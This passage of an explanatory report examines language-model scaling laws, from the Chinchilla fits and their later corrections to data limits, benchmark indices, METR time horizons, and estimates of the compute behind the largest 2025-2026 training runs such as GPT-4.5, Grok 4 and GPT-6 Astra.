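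The Hoffmann team at DeepMind trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and analyzed the results in three ways. First, they trained each model size for several lengths and noted which had the lowest loss at every level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and varied the model size within each. At a fixed budget, a model that is too small lacks capacity and one that is too large sees too little text, so the loss is lowest at a size in between. Third, they fitted a formula to all the runs. The optimal model size grew as compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 in the three analyses, compared with Kaplan's 0.73.

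DeepMind then tested the result on a large model. Its earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The team used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had lower prediction error than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. The team warned that some test passages may have leaked into Chinchilla's larger training set, but it is hard to doubt that Chinchilla predicts text better than Gopher.

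Hoffmann and colleagues were mostly wrong to blame the disagreement on Kaplan's learning-rate schedule, which controls how far each update moves the parameters during training. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced Kaplan's result and then changed the setup step by step, using over 900 training runs.

| Setup | Exponent for optimal model size |
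|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Compute of the output layer included | 0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Settings tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.50 |

Leaving out the output layer understates compute by about 10% for the larger models but by about 90% for the smallest. During warm-up, the learning rate climbs to its full value at the start of training. Kaplan's warm-up was so long that small models reached their optimal compute budget before it ended.

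Porian and colleagues also found that shorter warm-up and better tuning lowered the loss a lot in small models and barely at all in larger ones. A badly tuned small model therefore makes the curve look steeper than it is, and anyone who extends that curve will overestimate how much the next large run will lower the loss.

### The loss formula, worked through for this cluster

The formula that Hoffmann's team fitted is

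L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, the error that even a perfect predictor would make because the start of a text doesn't fully determine what comes next. A/N^α is the extra error from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra error from training on a limited amount of text. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

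The table applies them to two dense models with 20 tokens per parameter, one with GPT-4's training compute and one with that of the 100-day run. (GPT-4 itself probably had a different design.)

| | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.41 trillion | 3.8 trillion |
| Training tokens | 8.2 trillion | 75 trillion |
| Irreducible loss | 1.6900 | 1.6900 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.0458 | 0.0215 |
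| Loss from limited text | 0.0996 | 0.0535 |
| Predicted loss | 1.8354 | 1.7650 |

Using 85 times the compute lowers the loss by only 3.8%, but it lowers the part that training can still remove by 48%, from 0.145 to 0.075. The typical probability of the correct next token rises from 16.0% to 17.1%. These small gains multiply across tokens, so over a 1,000-token passage the larger model would give the true text more than 10^30 times the probability that the smaller model would.

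All of these numbers describe the same prediction, and none of them measures ability. The 3.8% figure understates the progress because most of the loss could never be removed. The 48% figure better measures progress towards perfect prediction, but it depends on the value of E, which researchers can only infer from the fitted curve.

By the same formula, halving the removable part of the loss again would take about 110 times more compute, or 1.8 × 10^29 FLOP. If all of Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP had gone into pretraining a dense model, its predicted loss would be 1.780, only 0.015 higher than the 100-day run's. In Kaplan's much smaller models, changing the random seed alone moved the loss by about 0.02.

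Kaplan's power law has no E term, and it gives a 20% fall in loss for the same 85-fold increase in compute. Much of the early optimism about scaling relied on such curves.

### The corrected fit and the floor

The constants published in the Chinchilla paper were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered 240 of the original data points from one of the paper's figures, reading size and compute from each dot's position and loss from its colour. The published formula fitted these points badly, for two reasons. First, β had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the text term by about 13% for a typical dataset. Second, the fitting software had stopped too early because the DeepMind team averaged the errors across runs instead of summing them. One of the lead DeepMind researchers confirmed this.

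The early stop also explains the strangely narrow confidence interval for the model-size exponent, from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) later found that the interval should be more than forty times as wide. Both reanalyses support the main finding that model size and the amount of training text should grow together. The corrected formula fits that finding better than the published one, because its optimum for Chinchilla's compute is around 20 tokens per parameter, while the published constants imply about 70.

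The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2,085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these, the predicted loss falls from 1.901 at GPT-4's compute to 1.855 for the 100-day run, and the removable part falls from 0.084 to 0.038. The removable part therefore still roughly halves, but the predicted loss for the 100-day run is higher than before. The old constants put it at 1.765, which is below even the new floor of 1.82.

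The data may not even show a floor. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to 117 models trained on computer code. Chinchilla's formula gave an irreducible loss of 0.22. The newer Farseer formula gave zero and fitted slightly better, with an average error of 0.82% against 1.03%. A floor of zero is hard to believe, since no predictor could guess every variable name a programmer will choose. But fits to such small models evidently can't determine the true value. The floor also depends on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens, so the Chinchilla values aren't constants of the English language.

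### How far the curve stretches

The 100-day run would use more than 500,000 times the compute of the largest budget in Hoffmann's fixed-budget experiments. Predictions can diverge widely over far shorter extrapolations. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for alternative constants that fitted each set at least as well as those from the standard procedure. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the estimates of how much compute it would take to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

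Part of that spread arises because the standard procedure often misses the best fit, but better fitting doesn't remove the problem. In an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed 75-fold.

This is less damaging to forecasts of loss than it sounds, because loss changes so slowly with compute. With the published Chinchilla constants, a 1% change in loss at the scale of the 100-day run corresponds to a four- to sixfold change in compute. A scaling law can therefore predict the loss of a planned run quite accurately and still be nearly useless for estimating how much compute a target loss requires.

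Researchers have also questioned the formula itself. In Chinchilla's version, extra text lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 1,000 models and found that the benefit of text depends on model size. Their Farseer law is

L(N, D) = e^(a₃N^γ + b₃) + e^(a₂N^β + b₂) × D^(−e^(a₁N^α + b₁))

The first term covers both the floor and the effect of model size. The second term covers the effect of training text, and both the term's size and the rate at which it shrinks with more text depend on N. Farseer has nine fitted constants, while Chinchilla's law has five. In tests outside the fitted range, including a model with 25.1 billion parameters, Farseer's average error was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for Chinchilla's law. Under Farseer, the best number of tokens per parameter rises with compute and is 20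 only at around 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP.

That advantage partly disappeared when Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta (2026) repeated the comparison in *Skaling*, fitting every law with the same software. On the largest held-out models in Farseer's own data, Farseer's error was 2.43% and Chinchilla's 2.46%. Farseer did worse than Chinchilla at predicting longer training, but far better when the team fitted both only to low-compute runs. The two studies may well differ because of the fitting method, since the Farseer paper used a special multi-stage procedure.

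The Meta team's own proposal adds a single constant, k, to Chinchilla's formula:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

If k is 1, this is Chinchilla's law. For other values, the effects of model size and the amount of training text depend on each other. On the team's own largest runs, at around 10^22 FLOP, the new law cut the error from 5.17% to 0.70%, but on Farseer's largest models it was barely better than the other laws. Videau and colleagues found that their law and Chinchilla's can differ 100-fold on the best number of tokens per parameter at frontier scale. The general shape of the curve is therefore much better established than the best way to divide compute between model size and training text at that scale.

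Each of these laws describes one fixed method, and a better network design or cleaner text shifts the whole curve. Mixtures of experts are the obvious example, and their laws need another variable, the share of parameters active for each token. According to the January 2025 study that supplied the token ratios used above for mixtures, activating one parameter in 8 is equivalent to training a dense model with about three times the compute, and activating one in 32 to using about six times. In the published Chinchilla formula, those gains would lower the 100-day run's predicted loss from 1.765 to about 1.754 and 1.747, respectively.

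### Whether there is enough text

Hoffmann's team fitted their law to runs that made less than one full pass through the dataset, so D in the formula counts tokens of unrepeated data. A dense model on this cluster would need about 75 trillion such tokens, and a mixture of experts up to 185 trillion. Without the 20-to-1 rule, the optimum for this budget is 65 trillion tokens under the corrected Chinchilla formula and about 240 trillion under the published one.

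Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, and Alibaba reported using 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025. Among public collections, FineWeb has 15 trillion tokens and RedPajama has 30 trillion. One raw extract of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, has 240 trillion, but most of that is junk or duplicates that developers filter out. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the world's usable public text amounts to about 300 trillion tokens, and plausibly between 100 and 1,000 trillion. That estimate already accounts for training on the same text several times.

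Repetition is the cheapest way to stretch a dataset. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to find out how much value a token keeps the second, fifth or fortieth time round. Their result fits the formula

D′ = U × [1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))]

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R the number of passes after the first, and D′ the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful. R* is a fitted constant of about 15.4. Up to about four passes, repeated text is almost as useful as new text. After that it becomes less useful, and even endless repetition could not make the dataset more useful than about 16 times as much fresh text.

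The next table applies this to the cluster, assuming a lab has either 15 trillion or 50 trillion good unique tokens. The higher number is a guess at what a well-resourced lab could collect.

| Design | Tokens needed | With 15 trillion unique | With 50 trillion unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 75 trillion | 5 passes, worth 68 trillion | 1.5 passes, worth 75 trillion |
| Mixture, 1 in 8 active | 131 trillion | 8.7 passes, worth 106 trillion | 2.6 passes, worth 127 trillion |
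| Mixture, 1 in 32 active | 185 trillion | 12.3 passes, worth 135 trillion | 3.7 passes, worth 174 trillion |

Even with only 15 trillion unique tokens, the shortfall would raise a dense run's predicted loss by less than 0.002. With the smaller dataset, the mixture-of-experts model with 1 in 8 parameters active would lose about 19% of its text's value, and the one with 1 in 32 active would lose about 27%. With the larger dataset, those figures would be about 3% and 6%. On this evidence, a run of this size has enough tokens.

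Muennighoff's team worked with less than a trillion tokens, so the formula may not hold for much larger collections. A collection of tens of trillions already repeats the same content in different words. It may contain thousands of explanations of the same equation, so another pass might add less than the formula implies. But larger collections also contain more facts that appear only once or twice, which a model learns better from a second pass. Without published experiments at this scale, it's hard to say which effect is larger.

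Data quality complicates the count further. Scaling laws assume that new tokens come from the same mixture as the old ones, but labs use their best sources first. Muennighoff's team found that a well-filtered half of a dataset, used twice, could beat the whole dataset used once. Developers already repeat some sources and use only part of others. Chinchilla, for example, was trained on 3.4 passes through Wikipedia but only about a fifth of its news collection.

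Labs can also make text by having a model rephrase existing documents, or write solutions to maths and programming problems that a program then checks. A model that trains on its own unfiltered output learns nothing new about the world, because it is only practising predictions it already makes. Selecting the correct solutions adds information that the model didn't have. This works best where correctness is easy to test, so it helps more with code than with history. It also takes a lot of compute, and generating 75 trillion tokens with a model of the same size could occupy the cluster for about as long as the training run itself. Generating a token takes only a third of the arithmetic of training on it, but chips do it much less efficiently.

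Images, audio and video offer far more raw data than text, and scanned documents and recorded speech can be converted directly into ordinary text. Video is harder to use because nobody can list every possible next frame, whereas a language model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training on video might teach a model a lot about how objects move without improving its text predictions much, and the formulas above don't cover that case.

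Halving the removable loss again would take 1.8 × 10^29 FLOP and, even for a dense model, about 780 trillion tokens, more than twice Epoch AI's central estimate of the usable supply of text. The need for data would grow especially fast for code. The exponents in *Scaling Laws for Code* imply that a tenfold increase in compute calls for about 4.2 times as much code but a model only 2.4 times as large.

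## Does lower prediction error bring greater ability?

Lower prediction error usually brings greater ability, but the error alone is a poor guide to which tasks a model will learn and when.

### Why loss and ability come apart

Take a 1,000-token solution to a maths problem in which ten tokens, such as a minus sign or the choice of method, decide whether the answer is right. (The numbers are invented.) If a better model gives the correct token a probability of 90% instead of 50% at each of those ten places, its average loss over the passage falls by

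10 × ln(0.9/0.5) / 1,000 ≈ 0.006

The chance of getting all ten tokens right rises from 0.1% to 35%. But a model could achieve the same fall in loss by predicting the other 990 tokens slightly better, for instance by raising a probability of 50% to 50.3% on each, and it would solve no more problems than before.

Long tasks make the relationship look even stranger. If a task has 50 steps and the model must get every one right, its chance of success is p^50, where p is its accuracy on a single step. Suppose each new model makes half as many errors per step as the last:

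| Model | Accuracy per step | Success on the 50-step task |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.001% |
| B | 90% | 0.5% |
| C | 95% | 8% |
| D | 97.5% | 28% |
| E | 98.75% | 53% |
| F | 99.4% | 73% |

Someone who tests only the whole task sees no improvement from A to B, then sees the success rate rise from 8% at C to 53% two models later, even though accuracy per step never jumped. Mistakes matter less in real tasks, because a model can often notice and fix them. A model that fixes half of its errors does as well as the next model in the table.

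A better measure may be the length of task, in steps, that a model completes half the time. By the same arithmetic, this is about 0.69 divided by the model's error rate per step, which gives 14 steps for model C, 27 for D and 55 for E. Each halving of the error rate doubles this length, so progress looks steady again.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, which made sudden jumps in ability a central topic in the debate about scaling. They called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small models' results. One example was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did far better.

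Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that most of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. When they scored GPT-3 models on arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, performance improved smoothly instead of jumping. A larger test set also showed that small models, which had seemed to score zero, were sometimes right. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image networks by choosing a harsh enough metric.

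This is the same effect as in the 50-step table, and it probably explains a lot of the early examples. But people often care about the harsh metric, because a program with one wrong line may not run. To forecast when a model will write working programs, a researcher has to convert the smooth measure back into the harsh one. Schaeffer and colleagues later showed why this is difficult for multiple-choice tests. A model may give the right answer a higher probability than before and still choose wrongly, because the probability of a wrong answer rose even more.

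Some jumps also remain when the metric is changed. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that performance on several tests, including MMLU, stayed at chance level until a model's loss fell below about 2.2, even when measured with smooth metrics. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) summarizes later research similarly, saying that well-chosen metrics remove only some of the irregularity.

In 2025, Rosie Zhao and colleagues offered an explanation that partly supports both sides. On simple artificial tasks, they repeated the same training run with different random seeds and found that the results fell into two groups, with some models learning the skill and others failing. The odds of success rose smoothly with model size, but any one series of models could show a sudden jump. If that carries over to large language models, it's a problem for a lab that can afford only one giant run, because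 it sees a single result rather than the average.

### How well forecasts of task performance have done

The best-known successful forecast of a model's ability is OpenAI's for GPT-4, reported in its March 2023 technical report. Before training finished, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models that had used at most a thousandth of the compute. It fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate instead of the plain score, because the logarithm registers an improvement from one success in a thousand attempts to one in a hundred. GPT-4's result was very close to the curve for the group of 23 problems shown in the report, but it did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

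The same report shows that extrapolating a trend in ability from smaller models can fail. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, where a model must judge whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, accuracy had fallen steadily as models got larger, but GPT-4 got nearly everything right.

A year later, in *Observational Scaling Laws*, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto studied the question without training any models. They collected benchmark scores for about 100 public models and found that three underlying factors explained nearly all the variation in the scores. Within a family of models built the same way, these factors rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but families differed in how much ability they gained from each unit of compute. Using the factors, Ruan and colleagues could predict the results of stronger models from those of weaker ones,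 including on some tasks that researchers had called emergent.

Those successes made task performance look more predictable than it generally is. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to an earlier study of 46 tasks and checked how many followed the usual formula,

y = a × e^(cx) + b

where y is the score on the task, x is the loss on a held-out text, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Only 18 of the 46, or 39%, did. On the others, scores fell as the models improved, rose and then fell, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to tell.

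The text used to measure loss also mattered. Lourie and colleagues compared two training datasets by their results on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. Which dataset looked better depended on whether they measured loss on web text or computer code. They also compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies. One of them, CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, improved smoothly in one study and erratically in the other.

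The 39% figure is probably too pessimistic about frontier models. One of the two studies covered only models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, and models that small score near chance on many tests, so noise easily hides a trend. For example, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in that study but did in the other, whose models covered a wider range of losses. Still, a lab can't know beforehand whether the task it cares about will be predictable.

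Loss predicts ability much better when the training text stays the same. A larger model and one trained for longer tend to do equally well on tasks if they reach the same loss. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025 that this holds across changes in scale, network design and even the way the text is split into tokens, provided the pretraining data is fixed. So lower loss does bring greater ability within one training recipe. But frontier labs change the recipe with nearly every model and then add reinforcement learning, which doesn't aim to lower loss. Researchers therefore have to measure ability directly to compare these labs' models.

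### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Any single benchmark is useful for only a year or two, because every model scores near zero at first and the best ones soon score near 100%. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining scores from many benchmarks (41 in June 2026, by Epoch AI's count). It links the easy old benchmarks to the hard new ones through models that were tested on some of the same benchmarks.

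The formula comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, meaning how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Two benchmarks with a difficulty of 145.4 show what the slope does. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

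Epoch AI originally found the values that best fitted the scores and reported one number for each model. In November 2026 it switched to a Bayesian method, which estimates a range of plausible values for every C, D and α together. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Epoch AI publishes the average for each model with a 90% interval, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in November 2026, at 174.

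The new method can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI enters 99.9% instead. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. It could, because under the formula, a model should score 99.9% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI when it is 33 points above the difficulty, but 99.99% only when it is 44 points above. The strongest models are the most exposed to this problem because they have the most 100% scores.

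A single number also hides differences between models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, found that Claude models scored higher on a coding benchmark than their overall capability implied, and lower on one that uses images.

Epoch AI doesn't use compute to calculate the index, so comparing the two is a fair test. Ho and colleagues did this within three generations of Meta's Llama models, since the models in each generation share the same methods and data but differ in size. They fitted

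C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute and b reflects the quality of the methods. The slope k was 0.18 for the original Llama, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, and they couldn't explain why the last was so low. On the scale they used, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. With the average slope, ten times the compute adds 0.39, a little over a third of that gap.

That is roughly 9 to 11 ECI points in today's units. The 100-day run would use 3.4 times Grok 4's compute, which at the same slope would add 5 or 6 points if nothing else changes. The frontier has recently been rising by 14 points a year.

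### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures ability in human working time, which is easier to picture. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a human. The horizon measures difficulty, and a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a person two hours in minutes.

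METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then makes six attempts at every task. METR fits a curve to the results,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where t is the time the task takes a person, β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. This is almost the same formula as the ECI's, with the logarithm of human time in place of a benchmark's difficulty.

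A time horizon of eight hours doesn't mean that a model can do a day of anybody's job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. The human times are for people new to the project, so someone who knows the code would often be faster.

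Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty for a model, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, so part of the early growth in horizons required little improvement in ability.

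By 2026 the tests were nearly too easy to measure the best models. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks of that length. With so few hard tasks, small choices in the analysis affect the results more. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, recent models' estimated horizons fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title includes a warning that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the update added much longer tasks and put the best models' horizon at about a working week.

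### Does ten times the compute mean five times the task length?

The figure of five comes from a blog post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*. The post plots METR's horizons against Epoch AI's estimates of each model's training compute and fits a line on logarithmic axes. The slope was 0.694, and 10^0.694 is about 5. Compute explained only 73% of the variation, less than the release date did. The fit was tighter for GPT models alone, but there were only four of them, and the multiplier fell to 3.2.

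The author also saw the main problem, which is that the trend doesn't isolate the effect of compute. Qwen2 72B used about as much training compute as GPT-3.5 but could do much longer tasks, because its developers had better methods. METR mostly tests the leading models of each period, and each generation has more compute and better methods than the last. The slope of a line through these models therefore includes the effects of everything that improved alongside compute.

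Plotting task length against physical compute alone could overstate the effect of compute, because methods improve at the same time. If task length grows as effective compute to the power 0.454, ten times the compute with unchanged methods makes tasks 2.8 times as long. If training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods make each unit of it three times as useful each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and task length 3.4-fold. Someone who plotted that growth against physical compute alone would conclude that ten times the compute makes tasks almost six times as long, about twice the true effect.

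In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated the 0.454 by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where training methods hardly differ. A single slope fitted both families well over about four orders of magnitude of compute. But they estimated the Qwen horizons from other benchmarks instead of running METR's tasks, and they measured the Llama horizons less carefully than METR usually does. The curve also flattened among the largest models. This was partly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, but some flattening remained after Whitfill and colleagues corrected for that. They don't regard the evidence as decisive.

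These differences grow quickly in a long forecast. The last column below shows the extra compute needed, if each slope held, to go from tasks that take a working week to tasks that take a working year, which are about 50 times as long.

| Models compared | Task length for 10× compute | Compute for 50× task length |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models over several years | 5× | 280× |
| Four GPT models | 3.2× | 2,200× |
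| Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, within each family | 2.8× | 5,500× |

The Llama slopes on the ECI scale offer a partial check. Ten times the compute raised a model's score by 9 to 11 points. When Epoch AI launched the index, it noted that 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the METR horizon, so ten times the compute should multiply task length by about four. But Epoch's conversion is based on models released over several years, which brings back some of the problem that comparing models within a family was meant to avoid.

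According to the post *METR Time Horizons*, the length of tasks AI models can complete grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year by early 2026. If training compute grew fivefold a year throughout, each tenfold increase in compute accompanied a 4.8-fold increase in task length in the earlier period and a 27-fold increase in the later one. Developers were also adding reinforcement learning and longer reasoning during those years, so compute alone can't account for the later figure.

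The original line is already out of date for the 600-exaFLOP/s cluster. It predicts that a model trained with 10^31 FLOP can do tasks of two and a half months, which implies tasks of four to five hours for the 100-day run's 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP. The best models of November 2026 can do tasks of about a working week. On the same line, that would take around 4 × 10^28 FLOP, or about 500 days on the whole of Colossus 2 at the utilisation assumed for the 100-day run.

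## What the largest training runs of 2025 and 2026 showed

The largest training runs of 2025 disappointed many people and those of 2026 impressed them, but no lab changed only the amount of compute. Labs had also mostly stopped publishing how much compute they used, so outsiders have to estimate it from chip counts, prices and remarks by executives.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Until then, each whole-numbered GPT model had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. Half a step on that trend is a factor of ten, which would put GPT-4.5 at about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, though OpenAI has never given a figure. The model was expensive to run. OpenAI charged 15 times as much per token for it as for GPT-4o, its main model at the time (Lockwood, 2026, *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*). OpenAI stopped offering GPT-4.5 to developers in July 2025.

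Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. He is guessing at OpenAI's private opinion, but that opinion would explain why the company dropped the model so quickly.

GPT-4.5 comes closer than most launches to a test of pretraining alone, because OpenAI hadn't trained it to reason at length before answering. Based on the Llama families, ten times the compute adds 9 to 11 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), or eight or nine months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. That is a real improvement, but GPT-4 was almost two years old when GPT-4.5 launched, and few customers would pay 15 times the price for the new model.

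GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Another hundredfold increase in training compute would have taken it to about 10^27 FLOP, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less pretraining compute than it had for GPT-4.5. Limited chip supply was part of the reason. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a 10^27-FLOP run would occupy at least 200,000 of them for months. Reinforcement learning on reasoning had also become a way to improve a model with much less compute, so OpenAI could finish a better reasoning model by the summer, which was too soon to complete a pretraining run ten times larger.

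A model's rank doesn't simply follow its training compute, but this doesn't show that extra pretraining had stopped working. To show that, OpenAI would have had to give GPT-4.5 the same reinforcement learning as GPT-5 and find that it performed no better than GPT-5, and it has published no such comparison. Epoch AI's researchers thought reinforcement learning couldn't keep growing at its 2025 rate for much more than a year, and they expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

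### Grok 3 and Grok 4

Elon Musk's company xAI said it trained Grok 3, released in February 2025, with ten times the compute of earlier leading models. It reported a further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute for Grok 4, released in July. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, but Transformer found estimates for xAI's largest run ranging from 10^26 to 10^27.

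xAI's Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers didn't find it much better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which were smaller. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks xAI tried to "brute force" a result because money is easier to find than better algorithms.

Such a result is compatible with the scaling laws, because each law applies to a single training recipe. If methods improve about threefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a lab that is a year behind needs three times the compute to match the leader. Grok 4 may simply reflect the extra compute needed to catch up. It is still some evidence against the view that the biggest cluster will produce the best model.

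### Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5

In 2026 large models came back into favour. Many observers took Anthropic's Mythos class of models, which includes Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as signs that bigger pretraining runs were again producing worthwhile gains. Neither company disclosed how much compute it used. Outside guesses for the Mythos generation are a little over 10^27 FLOP, but they are based mainly on how many chips Anthropic could probably get.

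The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* provides some of the best evidence for a jump in capability. The Center gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps, and human evaluators compare the results with what a paid professional delivered. Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, compared with 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best agent managed 2.5% when the test first came out. The Center also gave the new models better agent software, which explains some of the rise since then but probably not Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8.

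GPT-5.5 is a weaker example. It did worse than Opus 4.8 on the freelance projects. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar games.

Fable 5's lead didn't last long either. Opus 5, a later Anthropic model, costs less per coding task than the Fable line and is probably smaller. *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for OpenAI's next large model, lists scores for both Anthropic models on 18 capability tests, and Opus 5 is ahead on 11. Fable 5 keeps a clear lead on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems, scoring 87.8% against Opus 5's 73.2%. A large model may well keep its advantage longest on problems like these, but one benchmark is weak evidence for that.

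### How large the GPT-6 Astra run was

Training GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is the closest real case to training on a 600-exaFLOP/s cluster. Brockman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that it was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. OpenAI also described the run as its largest ever and said it took place at the Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

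Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, identified the chips as Grace Blackwells in NVLink72 racks. His wording was ambiguous, and PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) took 100,000 to be the number of racks. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million GPUs, far more than any known training cluster. Huang almost certainly meant 100,000 GPUs, which would fill about 1,400 racks.

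If the chips were GB200s, the cluster had at least 500 exaFLOP/s of dense FP8 compute, five-sixths of the 600-exaFLOP/s example. At the speed Nvidia measured for DeepSeek-V3, it would do 2 × 10^26 FLOP in two weeks and 1.4 × 10^27 in 100 days. OpenAI hasn't said how long the run lasted, which number format it used or how the compute was split between pretraining and reinforcement learning. You's forecast in autumn 2025 was that there would be no new 10^27-FLOP pretraining run until 2027. OpenAI would have reached that size sooner if it pretrained on this cluster for about 70 days.

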